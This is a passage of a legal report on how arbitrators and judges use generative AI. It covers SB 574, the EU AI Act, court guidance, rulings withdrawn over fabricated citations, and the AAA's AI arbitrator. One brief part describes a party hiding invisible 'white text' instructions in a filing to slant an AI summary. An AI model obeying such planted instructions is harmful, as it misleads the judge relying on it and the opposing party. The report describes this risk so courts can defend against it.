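The texts lead to different results for the steel contract. Suppose the chair asks an AI research tool for the leading cases on "wilful default", reads the three it returns, finds them sound and relies on two that the parties had already cited. Under the SVAMC guidelines, the chair need not tell anyone. Stockholm would encourage the tribunal to tell the parties, while Vienna leaves that to the chair. The AAA expects both the checking and the disclosure. Read literally, article 8.2 would bar the chair from using the tool at all.

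If the chair instead asks the software which reading of the clause is correct and then checks the answer, the case for Ciarb's caution is much stronger. Checking will expose an invented case or a misquotation, but it is less likely to expose an argument that the software left out. The guideline warns that an arbitrator may consider only those of the parties' arguments that an AI tool has selected, when the duty is to consider all of them. It also warns of "cognitive inertia", the tendency to stay with the first answer.

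There are good arguments against applying the rule literally. If a secretary's analysis is acceptable, as in *P v Q*, a careful arbitrator can treat a model's memo with the same caution. Some arbitrators already use AI to research earlier awards, which the rule, read literally, forbids. If a tribunal adopts a rule that its members will routinely break, a losing party can complain about the breach even if the award is sound.

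The dispute is over whether checking an answer amounts to forming a view, and the English and Dutch judges disagreed on this. Ciarb insists that arbitrators do their own research, which is closer to the English standard. An arbitrator who only checks an answer would meet the Dutch standard, and the AAA's "AI arbitrator" relies on something like it, since a person reviews a finished draft.

### California's Senate Bill 574

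Until 2026 arbitrators could treat all of this as advice. The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems for courts and dispute resolution as high-risk, but California's Senate Bill 574 addresses arbitrators directly. It adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process to any generative artificial intelligence tool". They also may not rely on information that generative AI produces outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. The section also preserves arbitrators' existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence.

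The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it became Chapter 858 of that year's statutes. It has no urgency clause or special starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law.

The bill began in February 2025 as a housing measure and gained its AI provisions by amendment on 5 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) named two models for the bill, the state's standard on judges' use of AI and a 2025 appeal decision about a lawyer who had filed fabricated quotations.

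The state law's clauses on arbitrators come from a different source, though. Their January wording closely matches guidelines that arbitration bodies wrote for voluntary use. The duty to "assume responsibility for all aspects of an award" is in article 8.4 of the Ciarb guideline, and the warning about tasks that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions" is in article 8.2. The ban on delegating any part of the decision-making process and the rule on information outside the record follow the SVAMC's Guidelines 6 and 7.

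In January there were six rules. An arbitrator could not:

- delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI
- let it replace independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence
- relinquish decision-making powers to it, or fail to avoid delegating tasks that could influence a decision
- rely on AI information from outside the record without prior disclosure
- assume that sources exist, or that the tool describes them accurately, when it cannot cite them verifiably
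- escape responsibility for any aspect of the award.

The Senate passed this version 39–0 on 29 January. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed four of the six rules on 13 August, leaving those on delegation and on information from outside the record. On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill 75–0 and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0.

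Lawyers will argue about what the deletions mean. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had observed that the clauses used "various synonyms for 'delegate'" and generally fell under one basic principle. If so, the Legislature removed only repetition. But courts often infer from a deletion that legislators did not want the deleted rule. On that view, a California arbitrator may now give AI a task that influences the decision, as long as the task does not amount to part of the decision-making process itself.

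That distinction will be hard to apply. If summarising the facts is part of deciding, as some practitioners believe, a court could hold that an arbitrator who reads only an AI summary has delegated part of the decision. But if "delegate" has the meaning that judges gave it in the cases on secretaries, an arbitrator who reads the submissions and uses a summary to find things in them has delegated nothing.

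The rule on information outside the record plainly covers a factual claim that a chatbot supplies and neither side has mentioned. It is less clear whether the rule covers an AI memo on the law, because published cases are not evidence in the record in the ordinary sense. In *AI in ADR*, Puri (2026), a mediator and former San Francisco judge, thought that this clause seemed to be aimed at legal research, and that arbitrators would have to disclose whenever they rely on AI-generated information. An arbitrator can avoid the question with little effort by disclosing the memo and inviting comment.

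The Legislature also left enforcement vague. Bloomberg Law's *California Nears Becoming First to Set Attorney AI Guardrails* reported that violators would face sanctions from the State Bar, which regulates lawyers. That fits lawyers better than arbitrators, who need not be lawyers. The State Bar's certification programme for arbitrators and mediators is voluntary. Section 1282.1 sets no penalty, and legislators did not say what should happen to an award when an arbitrator breaks the rule.

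### The AAA's objection and its AI arbitrator

The AAA was the only opponent on the committee's list in July, and it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In its letter, it noted that it had already published standards for AI in dispute resolution, several of which matched the bill's aims, and had given its arbitrators separate guidance. It asked for "thoughtful calibration" so that well-intentioned safeguards would not impede innovation or the responsible adoption of new technology.

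The AAA had an obvious commercial interest in the bill's wording, although the passages the committee quoted do not mention its AI arbitrator. It launched the system in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes in which both parties opt in. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend it to larger and more complex cases, including consumer and employment disputes. In Puri's opinion, the bill's January text would have made such a system almost unusable in California. The August deletions removed the clauses hardest to reconcile with it, but there is no public evidence that the AAA's letter caused the deletions.

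ComplexDiscovery notes that it is unclear whether the final text still prohibits the AI arbitrator. The AAA can argue that a person reviews, revises and issues every award. Senator Thomas Umberg, who wrote the bill, told a committee that a human would have to "make ultimate decisions with respect to arbitration", according to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026), and the AAA's procedure meets that description. The AAA can also make the technical argument that Section 1282.1 restricts what *an arbitrator* delegates. Under this scheme, the parties choose the software and the AAA runs it, so the human arbitrator receives the draft without delegating anything.

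The enacted words, however, are broader than Umberg's explanation. They cover any part of the process, and a system that weighs the evidence, applies the law and proposes a result performs several parts. The Legislature also made no exception for parties who consent. A court might also find the technical argument too clever, because an arbitrator who adopts a machine's reasoning has let the machine do that reasoning, regardless of who ran it.

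Much may therefore depend on whether the reviewing arbitrator forms a view before opening the draft. As with a secretary's memo, an arbitrator who does so is safer than one who starts with the draft and looks for mistakes. The AAA could reduce its risk in California by requiring arbitrators to read the parties' documents before the draft, though the product would then save less time.

The rule on outside information should cause less trouble. The parties supply the documents and comment on the system's summary of their claims, and the AAA says the software does not consult the internet or other public sources. But its developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A party could argue that a line of reasoning in the draft came from those awards and not from the record, but would find it very hard to prove.

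### Whether federal law displaces the rule

A party who wants an AI-drafted award may argue that California had no power to interfere. Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 because courts were reluctant to enforce arbitration agreements. The Act makes written arbitration clauses in contracts involving commerce enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, and the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly used this doctrine against state rules that discriminate against arbitration or obstruct it.

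The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill safe because it gives guidelines for using AI in arbitration and does not affect whether claims go to arbitration. That reason does not settle the question, because in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that also concerned how an arbitration would run. The rule in effect let consumers demand class-wide arbitration. The committee was also analysing the January text, before anyone had tested it against an AI product that parties had chosen.

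David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI would risk pre-emption, because precedent forbids state policies that interfere with "fundamental attributes of arbitration". The parties' freedom to design their own procedure may well be such an attribute. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says the 1925 Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and that those terms might now include AI. But she doubts that the Act would support an award that no human had approved.

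California can reply that states have long regulated arbitrators through ethics rules and procedural codes. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the Supreme Court let a California court apply the state's arbitration procedure because the parties had chosen California law in their contract. The state can also argue that section 1282.1 protects a decision by the arbitrator the parties agreed on, which the federal Act presupposes. Horton also allows that the pre-emption risk would disappear if the Supreme Court held that the Act itself prohibits automated arbitration.

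The strength of the pre-emption argument depends on what the parties agreed to. If an arbitrator secretly pastes the submissions into a chatbot and adopts its conclusion, section 1282.1 protects the parties' agreement, and it is hard to see what federal policy it obstructs. If two construction companies have opted in writing to the AAA's AI arbitrator, the section would block a procedure they both chose, and the conflict with the federal Act is much clearer. A court could avoid that conflict by reading "delegate" narrowly and holding that a human arbitrator who properly reviews the AI's draft has delegated nothing. The parties would then argue about how thorough the review was.

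## What judges are told about AI, and what happened when they relied on it

Senate Bill 574 is much less strict with judges than with arbitrators. For judges, it only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to "publicly revisit" its existing standard on AI and revise it as necessary. Daily Journal reported that legislators amended the bill in June 2026 to make judges disclose whether they, or anyone who researched or drafted an order, had relied on generative AI. The governor signed a version without that requirement.

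According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, from January 2027 California lawyers must tell the court if they used generative AI in any document they submit, and must personally verify every citation. Judges are only advised to consider disclosing their own AI use and to take "reasonable steps" to check accuracy.

California's advice to judges on using generative AI to decide cases is Standard 10.80, which appears with Rule 10.430 in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Rule 10.430 is binding, and it required every state court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover all use by court staff, but use by judges only outside their adjudicative role. Standard 10.80 covers judges when they decide cases. It is advisory, and each of its instructions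 begins with "should". Judicial independence probably explains why it is not binding, since an administrative body that told judges how to work through a case would come close to interfering in the decision.

Standard 10.80 also has no rule against delegating decisions to AI. Its five points concern confidentiality, discrimination, accuracy, biased content and disclosure. For anything else, the advisory committee refers judges to existing law and the state's Code of Judicial Ethics.

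### Four kinds of guidance

Other judiciaries have been more explicit. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines forbid judges to delegate decisions. The D.C. Courts, the local courts of Washington, D.C., adopted a policy in July 2025 under which users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool", as quoted in the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. New York's state courts have an interim policy that limits judges and staff to specified kinds of AI model. According to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, it binds every judge and employee.

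The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, issued a stricter ban in July 2025 for the district courts it supervises. Judges there may not use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, each court must keep a record of every use, and anyone who breaks the policy risks disciplinary action. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations, which do not bind judges while in draft.

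A bare ban on delegating decisions leaves it largely unclear whether a judge may read an AI memo and agree with it. The cases on tribunal secretaries exposed the same weakness. Some judiciaries have therefore sorted tasks by how suitable they are for AI. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) lists summarising text and administrative work as potentially useful applications, and legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended". Under the guidance, judges must always read the underlying documents themselves.

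They also warn about "white text", which a party formats so that people can't see it but software can still read it. A party could hide an instruction in a filing this way, and a judge who relied on an AI summary might receive a version slanted by that party. A judge who also reads the filing has some chance of noticing the mismatch.

The English guidance advises judges against using AI for legal analysis on the grounds that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The strongest models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the judiciary will need a different reason if it wants to keep the advice. The duty to read the documents does not depend on how well the software performs.

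American guidance on legal research is more permissive than the English advice. A list in Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) allows AI legal research if the developer trained the tool on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. It also allows judges to have AI draft routine administrative orders and summarise depositions, exhibits and briefs. The difference is partly because the English advice is aimed mainly at public chatbots. It still matters in practice, because federal judges use AI for legal research more often than for any other task, according to the Northwestern survey.

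*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025) warns that judges who take information, analysis or advice from AI may rely on outside influences that the parties have had no chance to address or rebut. Five judges and a professor of law and computer science wrote the guidelines, according to LawNext's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025). Their concern applies even to an excellent tool, and the same concern led California to make arbitrators disclose AI information from outside the record.

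Brazil's National Council of Justice set out the most detailed division of tasks in Resolution 615 of March 2025, which binds the country's courts. The resolution prohibits systems that do not allow human review or that predict crime from a person's character or behaviour. It treats AI as high-risk when the system weighs evidence or draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Drafting help counts as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final text.

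Few judiciaries make judges disclose their use of AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court went furthest in judgment T-323 of 2024, which requires judges to be open about whether and how they used AI. On the court's orders, the body that administers the judiciary wrote guidelines in December 2024. In England, judges generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. But in 2025 an English tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents in an application, and stated that the evaluation was entirely his own.

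Brazil compromises between these positions. The judge chooses whether to mention AI help in the decision, but the court's internal system must log it automatically. That seems better than leaving the matter to each judge's conscience, because a log preserves evidence in case someone later challenges the decision, and the judge does not have to annotate every ruling.

The U.S. federal judiciary mostly urges caution. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it had sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The guidance "cautions against" delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. It recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions and independent checking of all AI output, and it advises users to consider whether and to whom they should disclose AI use. It also encourages courts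 to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The office called these suggestions "temporary guideposts" until it had a permanent policy. UNESCO's guidelines for courts, finished in December 2025, are also general, setting out principles such as proportionality, transparency and human oversight.

The texts also differ in legal force.

| Text | Date | Force | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
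| Colombia, judgment T-323 | August 2024 | Constitutional Court judgment | Disclosure, and AI may not replace the judge's reasoning |
| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines | 2024 | Advice | No delegation of decisions |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | March 2025 | Binding regulation for courts | Tasks sorted by risk |
| Kerala High Court policy | July 2025 | Binding on the state's district courts | No AI findings or judgments |
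| D.C. Courts policy | July 2025 | Court policy | No delegation of decisions |
| U.S. federal interim guidance | July 2025 | Temporary advice | Caution |
| California, Standard 10.80 | September 2025 | Advice, with a revisit ordered by statute | Caution |
| England and Wales guidance | October 2025 | Advice | Tasks sorted by usefulness |
| UNESCO guidelines | December 2025 | International advice | Caution |
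| Supreme Court of India regulations | June 2026 | Draft | Not yet settled |

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses in an annex. One entry covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, but the preamble limits this part to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, which should include arbitration. The preamble also states that the final decision must remain with a human, though a preamble explains a law and does not itself impose duties.

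Courts may use "high-risk" AI systems, but the systems are regulated. The developer must manage risks, document the system, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. The court that uses it must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and keep the logs for at least six months. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The logs might help a party who suspects that a judge let software decide, if the court allowed access to them.

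These duties do not cover all court software. The preamble excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments. The Act also exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or merely prepares for an assessment. This exemption should cover software that polishes a judge's finished reasons, but not software that recommends an interpretation of a contract.

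Summarising is awkward to classify because a vendor will describe it as preparation, while anyone who believes it is part of fact-finding will call it assistance in interpreting facts. The vendor makes the first assessment, but must document its reasons and register the system.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and developers do not usually market general chatbots for judging. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the developer's duties. It is unsettled whether a judge would take on those duties by pasting a file into a general chatbot. That would be an odd result, because few judges could carry them out.

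The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them for this category until 2 December 2027. Until then, European judges depend mainly on national law and on guidance like that in other countries.

### Two withdrawn rulings

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a lawyer for the company wrote to the court that the opinion misstated case outcomes and contained invented quotations, some attributed to the defendants. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, although the company had not asked for reconsideration, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. By then the plaintiffs in another shareholder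 case had cited it as authority, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law, including "critical race theory". The state's lawyers asked for clarification two days later, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date.

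Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October 2025 to ask whether they or their staff had used generative AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and answer tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. Both judges described the faulty text as an early draft that chambers had posted by mistake, before the usual layers of review.

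Neals already prohibited using AI to research or draft opinions, though only by word of mouth. Wingate had no rules on AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both chambers had a review procedure that included citation-checking software, but both issued their drafts without completing it. The absence of an AI policy therefore cannot be the main explanation. Neither judge's chambers had a step that stopped an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket.

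The Washington Times also reports that both judges signed the rulings. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft before it went out. This matters for the non-delegation rule because a judge who formed a view and then let a clerk post the wrong file made an administrative mistake, while a judge who signed an unread draft left the decision to the clerk and whatever the clerk had used. Wingate maintained that the errors came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. If he had reached that outcome himself, the distinction is fair, but the parties had no way to check whether he had.

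Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened the review of opinions. He also noted that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid. Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and told staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

Wingate's measures look more useful, because they would catch a fake case whether it came from a chatbot, a lawyer's brief or a clerk. A ban depends on the intern obeying it, and Neals's intern had already disobeyed one. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought the courts would gain more by embracing the technology than by prohibiting it. But that argument is about the benefits of AI, and neither embracing nor prohibiting it would have helped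 in these two cases unless somebody checked the draft.

Grassley had also asked both judges to put the original rulings back on the public docket. Both defended removing them, saying litigants might otherwise rely on flawed text. A notice at the top of each old ruling would have met that concern. Grassley then urged every federal judge to adopt formal measures against misuse of AI in chambers, according to the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

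### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, later raised it at oral argument, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

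On 22 October 2026 a three-judge panel cancelled the preliminary injunction that Wingate had issued after the temporary order, and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith referred to "extraordinarily grave errors" and "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also suggested that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. One judge joined the whole opinion, and the third joined only the final paragraph, which stated the result.

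The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a trial judge, but the panel found that both of the court's tests for doing so were met. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). However, it devoted ten pages to telling the next judge how to read the law.

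The ruling is weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggest, because the majority also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which would be a reason to cancel an injunction no matter who drafted it. The fabrications and the district court's handling of them probably mattered more for the reassignment. The district court had refused to restore the original order and had called the mistakes "clerical". Smith wrote that the panel was "lucky" to have the original, because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

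The mistake hurt the teachers, professors, students and parents who had sued, though they had done nothing wrong. Fifteen months after the first order, Mississippi can again enforce the law against their schools while a new judge starts on the case. The plaintiffs may still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case.

### A lawyer's draft in Georgia

A judge can adopt AI errors without using AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a judge of the Georgia Court of Appeals described a divorce that the husband had obtained after publishing notice instead of having the papers delivered to his wife. She had moved to Texas and argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused to reopen the case, and its order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have prepared the order. American trial judges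 commonly ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign.

The wife's lawyers pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond to this and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request for legal fees. The appeals court could only speculate that AI had written the brief, and it made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

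The court cancelled the order on 30 June 2025 and directed the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The wife had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. That would normally have defeated her appeal, because appeals courts presume that a trial court followed the law. The judges held that this presumption was rebutted because the order itself cited two non-existent cases. They did not discipline the trial judge, who had signed the order without looking up either case.

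Banning AI in chambers does not protect against this kind of error. Wingate's practice of attaching a printed copy of each cited case would have exposed both fake cases before the judge signed.

### Cases outside the United States

In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge's written reasons contained a chatbot's message offering an edited passage ready to copy and paste. The message left it unclear which parts of the reasoning were the judge's own, so the court ordered a new trial before a different judge without needing to decide whether the defendant was guilty.

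Colombia's T-323 judgment, by contrast, concerned a judge who had been open about using AI. In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge for an autistic child's therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted such children from the fees and included the questions and answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified a decision before turning to the chatbot. The order of events had also helped the arbitrators in *P v Q*.

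In 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, rejected an objection in a property dispute and cited four rulings that did not exist. The losing side discovered this and went to the state's High Court. The judge explained that the citations came from an AI tool, used for the first time, and had seemed genuine.

In January 2026 the High Court left the order in place, because the judge had applied the correct legal principles despite the fake authorities. The losing side then went to the Supreme Court of India, which took up the wider issue in February and remarked that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error of reasoning.

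The High Court had to decide whether the order was right, while the Supreme Court was troubled by how a judge had produced it. Both courts can be correct, and courts have separate remedies for the two problems.

### Withdrawal, appeal and discipline

Withdrawal is the quickest remedy. In the American federal system, a judge can generally revise any ruling until the case ends, so Neals could withdraw his opinion within a day of receiving the letter. But withdrawal works only if somebody finds the mistake. In New Jersey, Mississippi, Georgia and Vijayawada, the losing side found it. A litigant without a lawyer may well not check the judge's citations.

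Withdrawing an opinion also leaves the judge in control of the evidence. Neals wrote in a footnote to the final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued" a draft, but he did not mention ChatGPT. The public learned about the intern only because a senator asked. Courts could easily fix this by keeping the original on the docket, marking it as withdrawn and giving the reason.

An appeal protects the parties better, but an appeals court reviews the result more than the reasons. American appeals courts may uphold a ruling on any ground that the record supports, and a federal statute requires them to ignore errors that do not affect the parties' substantial rights (the harmless-error rule). If a judge cites an invented case for a principle that a dozen real cases support, the appeals court can substitute a real one and uphold the order. The High Court upheld the Vijayawada order for this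 reason. A new hearing in such a case would take both sides time and money and produce the same result.

An appeals court can make this repair when the error is on a point of law, which it can settle as well as the trial judge could. It is much less able to redo findings of fact or choices that the law leaves to the trial judge. In the Georgia case, the outcome depended on whether the husband had searched diligently for his wife. The trial court had considered this at a hearing, but the appeal judges had no transcript of it. They could not work out what the order would have been without the fake cases, so they sent the whole question back.

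Courts also refuse to excuse some defects, however sound the outcome. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), a magistrate judge had presided over jury selection in a criminal trial without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this had made any difference, because a defendant has a basic right to have a person with authority preside over the critical stages of the trial. By analogy, a party who could prove that software had decided the case would have a strong argument for a new decision, even if the first one was right. In the American cases described here, the appeals courts treated the fabrications as errors in a judge's order and did not find that someone or something else had made the decision.

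The rule that a judge must decide personally is hard to enforce on appeal. An invented citation is easy to prove and often harmless, while letting AI decide the case would be much more serious but leaves no trace if the citations are real and the result is defensible. Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-generated errors includes some rulings in which parties alleged that a judge had used AI and nobody confirmed it. Parties notice a judge's use of AI mainly when the output is bad, so appeals will uncover less of it as the tools improve.

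Judges can be disciplined for their conduct whether or not they reached the right result. A lawyer who files invented cases can face fines and a referral to the bar, as the Georgia lawyer's penalty shows. Discipline for judges is slower and more lenient. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against an American federal judge, but the reviewing judge may dismiss a complaint that only attacks the merits of a ruling. That limit protects judges from litigants who are angry about losing, and it should not cover a complaint that a judge never read the order. Only Congress can remove a federal judge from office, through impeachment.

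In the two federal cases, the known consequences for individuals fell mostly on staff. Neals and Wingate each wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the intern and the clerk, but neither described that action. Wingate also lost his assignment to the case more than a year later. Kerala, by contrast, threatens both judges and staff with discipline.

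## Decisions drafted by AI and signed by a person

In New Jersey and Mississippi, drafts written with the help of AI became court rulings because nobody in chambers finished checking them. The AAA built its AI arbitrator around having a person check the draft, and some courts also give judges machine-made drafts or recommendations. Experiments on judges, doctors and lay people give some reason to doubt the assumption behind these schemes, that a person who can change a draft is still the one deciding.

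### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator began with two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone and now also takes commercial disputes of the same kind, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out what the parties agree to when they opt in.

The claimant files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause. The claimant also pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant and, where the contract already provides for AAA arbitration, moves the case to its ordinary procedure.

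The two sides then take turns filing written arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. Neither the software nor the arbitrator may consider anything else. The software summarises each side's filings, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The software then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, both sides' positions and a list of the key issues. The parties can send the arbitrator comments on this account.

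The software also chooses the arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The parties do not rank candidates as they usually would, and can only object to the person selected. The pool had fewer than ten arbitrators in December 2025, according to the construction lawyers Bates and Torres-Fowler in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025). The AAA's page now lists 17.

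In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the journalist Feiner describes the series of screens the arbitrator works through. The first screens show the key issues, and the arbitrator can approve or edit each one. The software then analyses each issue, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The award is due five business days after the parties' time for comments ends.

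| Stage | What the parties can do | What the arbitrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the filings | Confirm or correct them | Read them |
| Case account, timeline and key issues | Read and comment | Read the parties' comments and edit the issues |
| Analysis of each issue | Nothing, because they never see it | Read and comment |
| Draft award | Nothing, because they never see it | Approve, edit or rewrite |
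| Signed award | Ask for clerical corrections within ten business days | Correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors only |

The parties' check is the best part of this design. In an ordinary arbitration, a party learns that the arbitrator misunderstood its case when the award arrives, usually too late to correct the mistake. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, told Feiner that parties like the tool because it makes them feel heard.

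If the steel supplier and its buyer used the system for their dispute over "wilful default", both could correct the software's summary of their arguments about the phrase, but neither would see its analysis of which argument is better or learn whether the arbitrator had changed any of it. They would have trouble finding out later, because under the rules the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses, and the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release. Three lawyers at Winston & Strawn, writing in the same commentary, accept this secrecy for simple cases but think complex ones may call for disclosure of the draft.

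Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" for the arbitrator to review. This describes the software's role more accurately than the statement on the AAA's page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". By the time the arbitrator opens the draft, the software has proposed a winner, a sum of money and who pays the costs.

The rules do not expressly require the arbitrator to read the parties' filings or form a tentative view before seeing the software's analysis. The arbitrator can edit the list of issues before the software drafts the decision, which is better than a single check at the end. However, the first opinion on the merits that the arbitrator reads is the one the software generates.

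### Training and projected savings

The system runs on OpenAI's models. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Bates and Torres-Fowler report about 1,400 documents-only cases from a two-year period. The two figures may be counts of different things. The software also refers to AAA handbooks when it drafts, in which arbitrators explain how they assess the parts of a case.

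Training on past awards should make results more consistent, but it will also carry over any habits those awards share. Guadalupe, another contributor to the commentary, gives the example of past awards that favoured homeowners over contractors. A reviewing arbitrator from the same profession may well have the same habits and see nothing to correct. In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), Bates and Torres-Fowler add that it will be hard to find other groups of cases with enough suitable awards for training, which matters more now that the AAA accepts commercial disputes.

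The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI Arbitrator produces awards 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. These figures are projections, although the AAA's page calls them "early results". The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, before the launch, gave very similar numbers and attributed them to "early testing". According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The AAA's page gives no count of awards since then.

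The projections also do not fit together well. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. That is a saving of 50% at the low ends of the ranges and 40% at the high ends, about twice the advertised figure. Under the rules, if both sides use all the time allowed and nobody files a counterclaim, the steps from filing to award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, before adding the time for comments. That is as long as an ordinary case, so the time saving depends largely on parties filing early, which they could do without AI.

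The cost saving is more plausible, because it comes from cutting the arbitrator's reading time. With the software, the arbitrator begins with a summary instead of what might be hundreds of pages of documents. But in the commentary, Richman and Sabbath, two lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery, write that an arbitrator who relies on the software without independently reviewing the evidence is more likely to make mistakes, and that one who does review it may save little time or money.

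The American Arbitration Association (AAA) relies mainly on its arbitrators to be conscientious. It trains them to review AI analyses and holds them responsible for errors. *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment*, an essay on the AAA's website, addresses the worry that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts. Its preferred view is that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few cases, but it is a poor reason to expect vigilance after hundreds of them.

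### Drafts and recommendations in court

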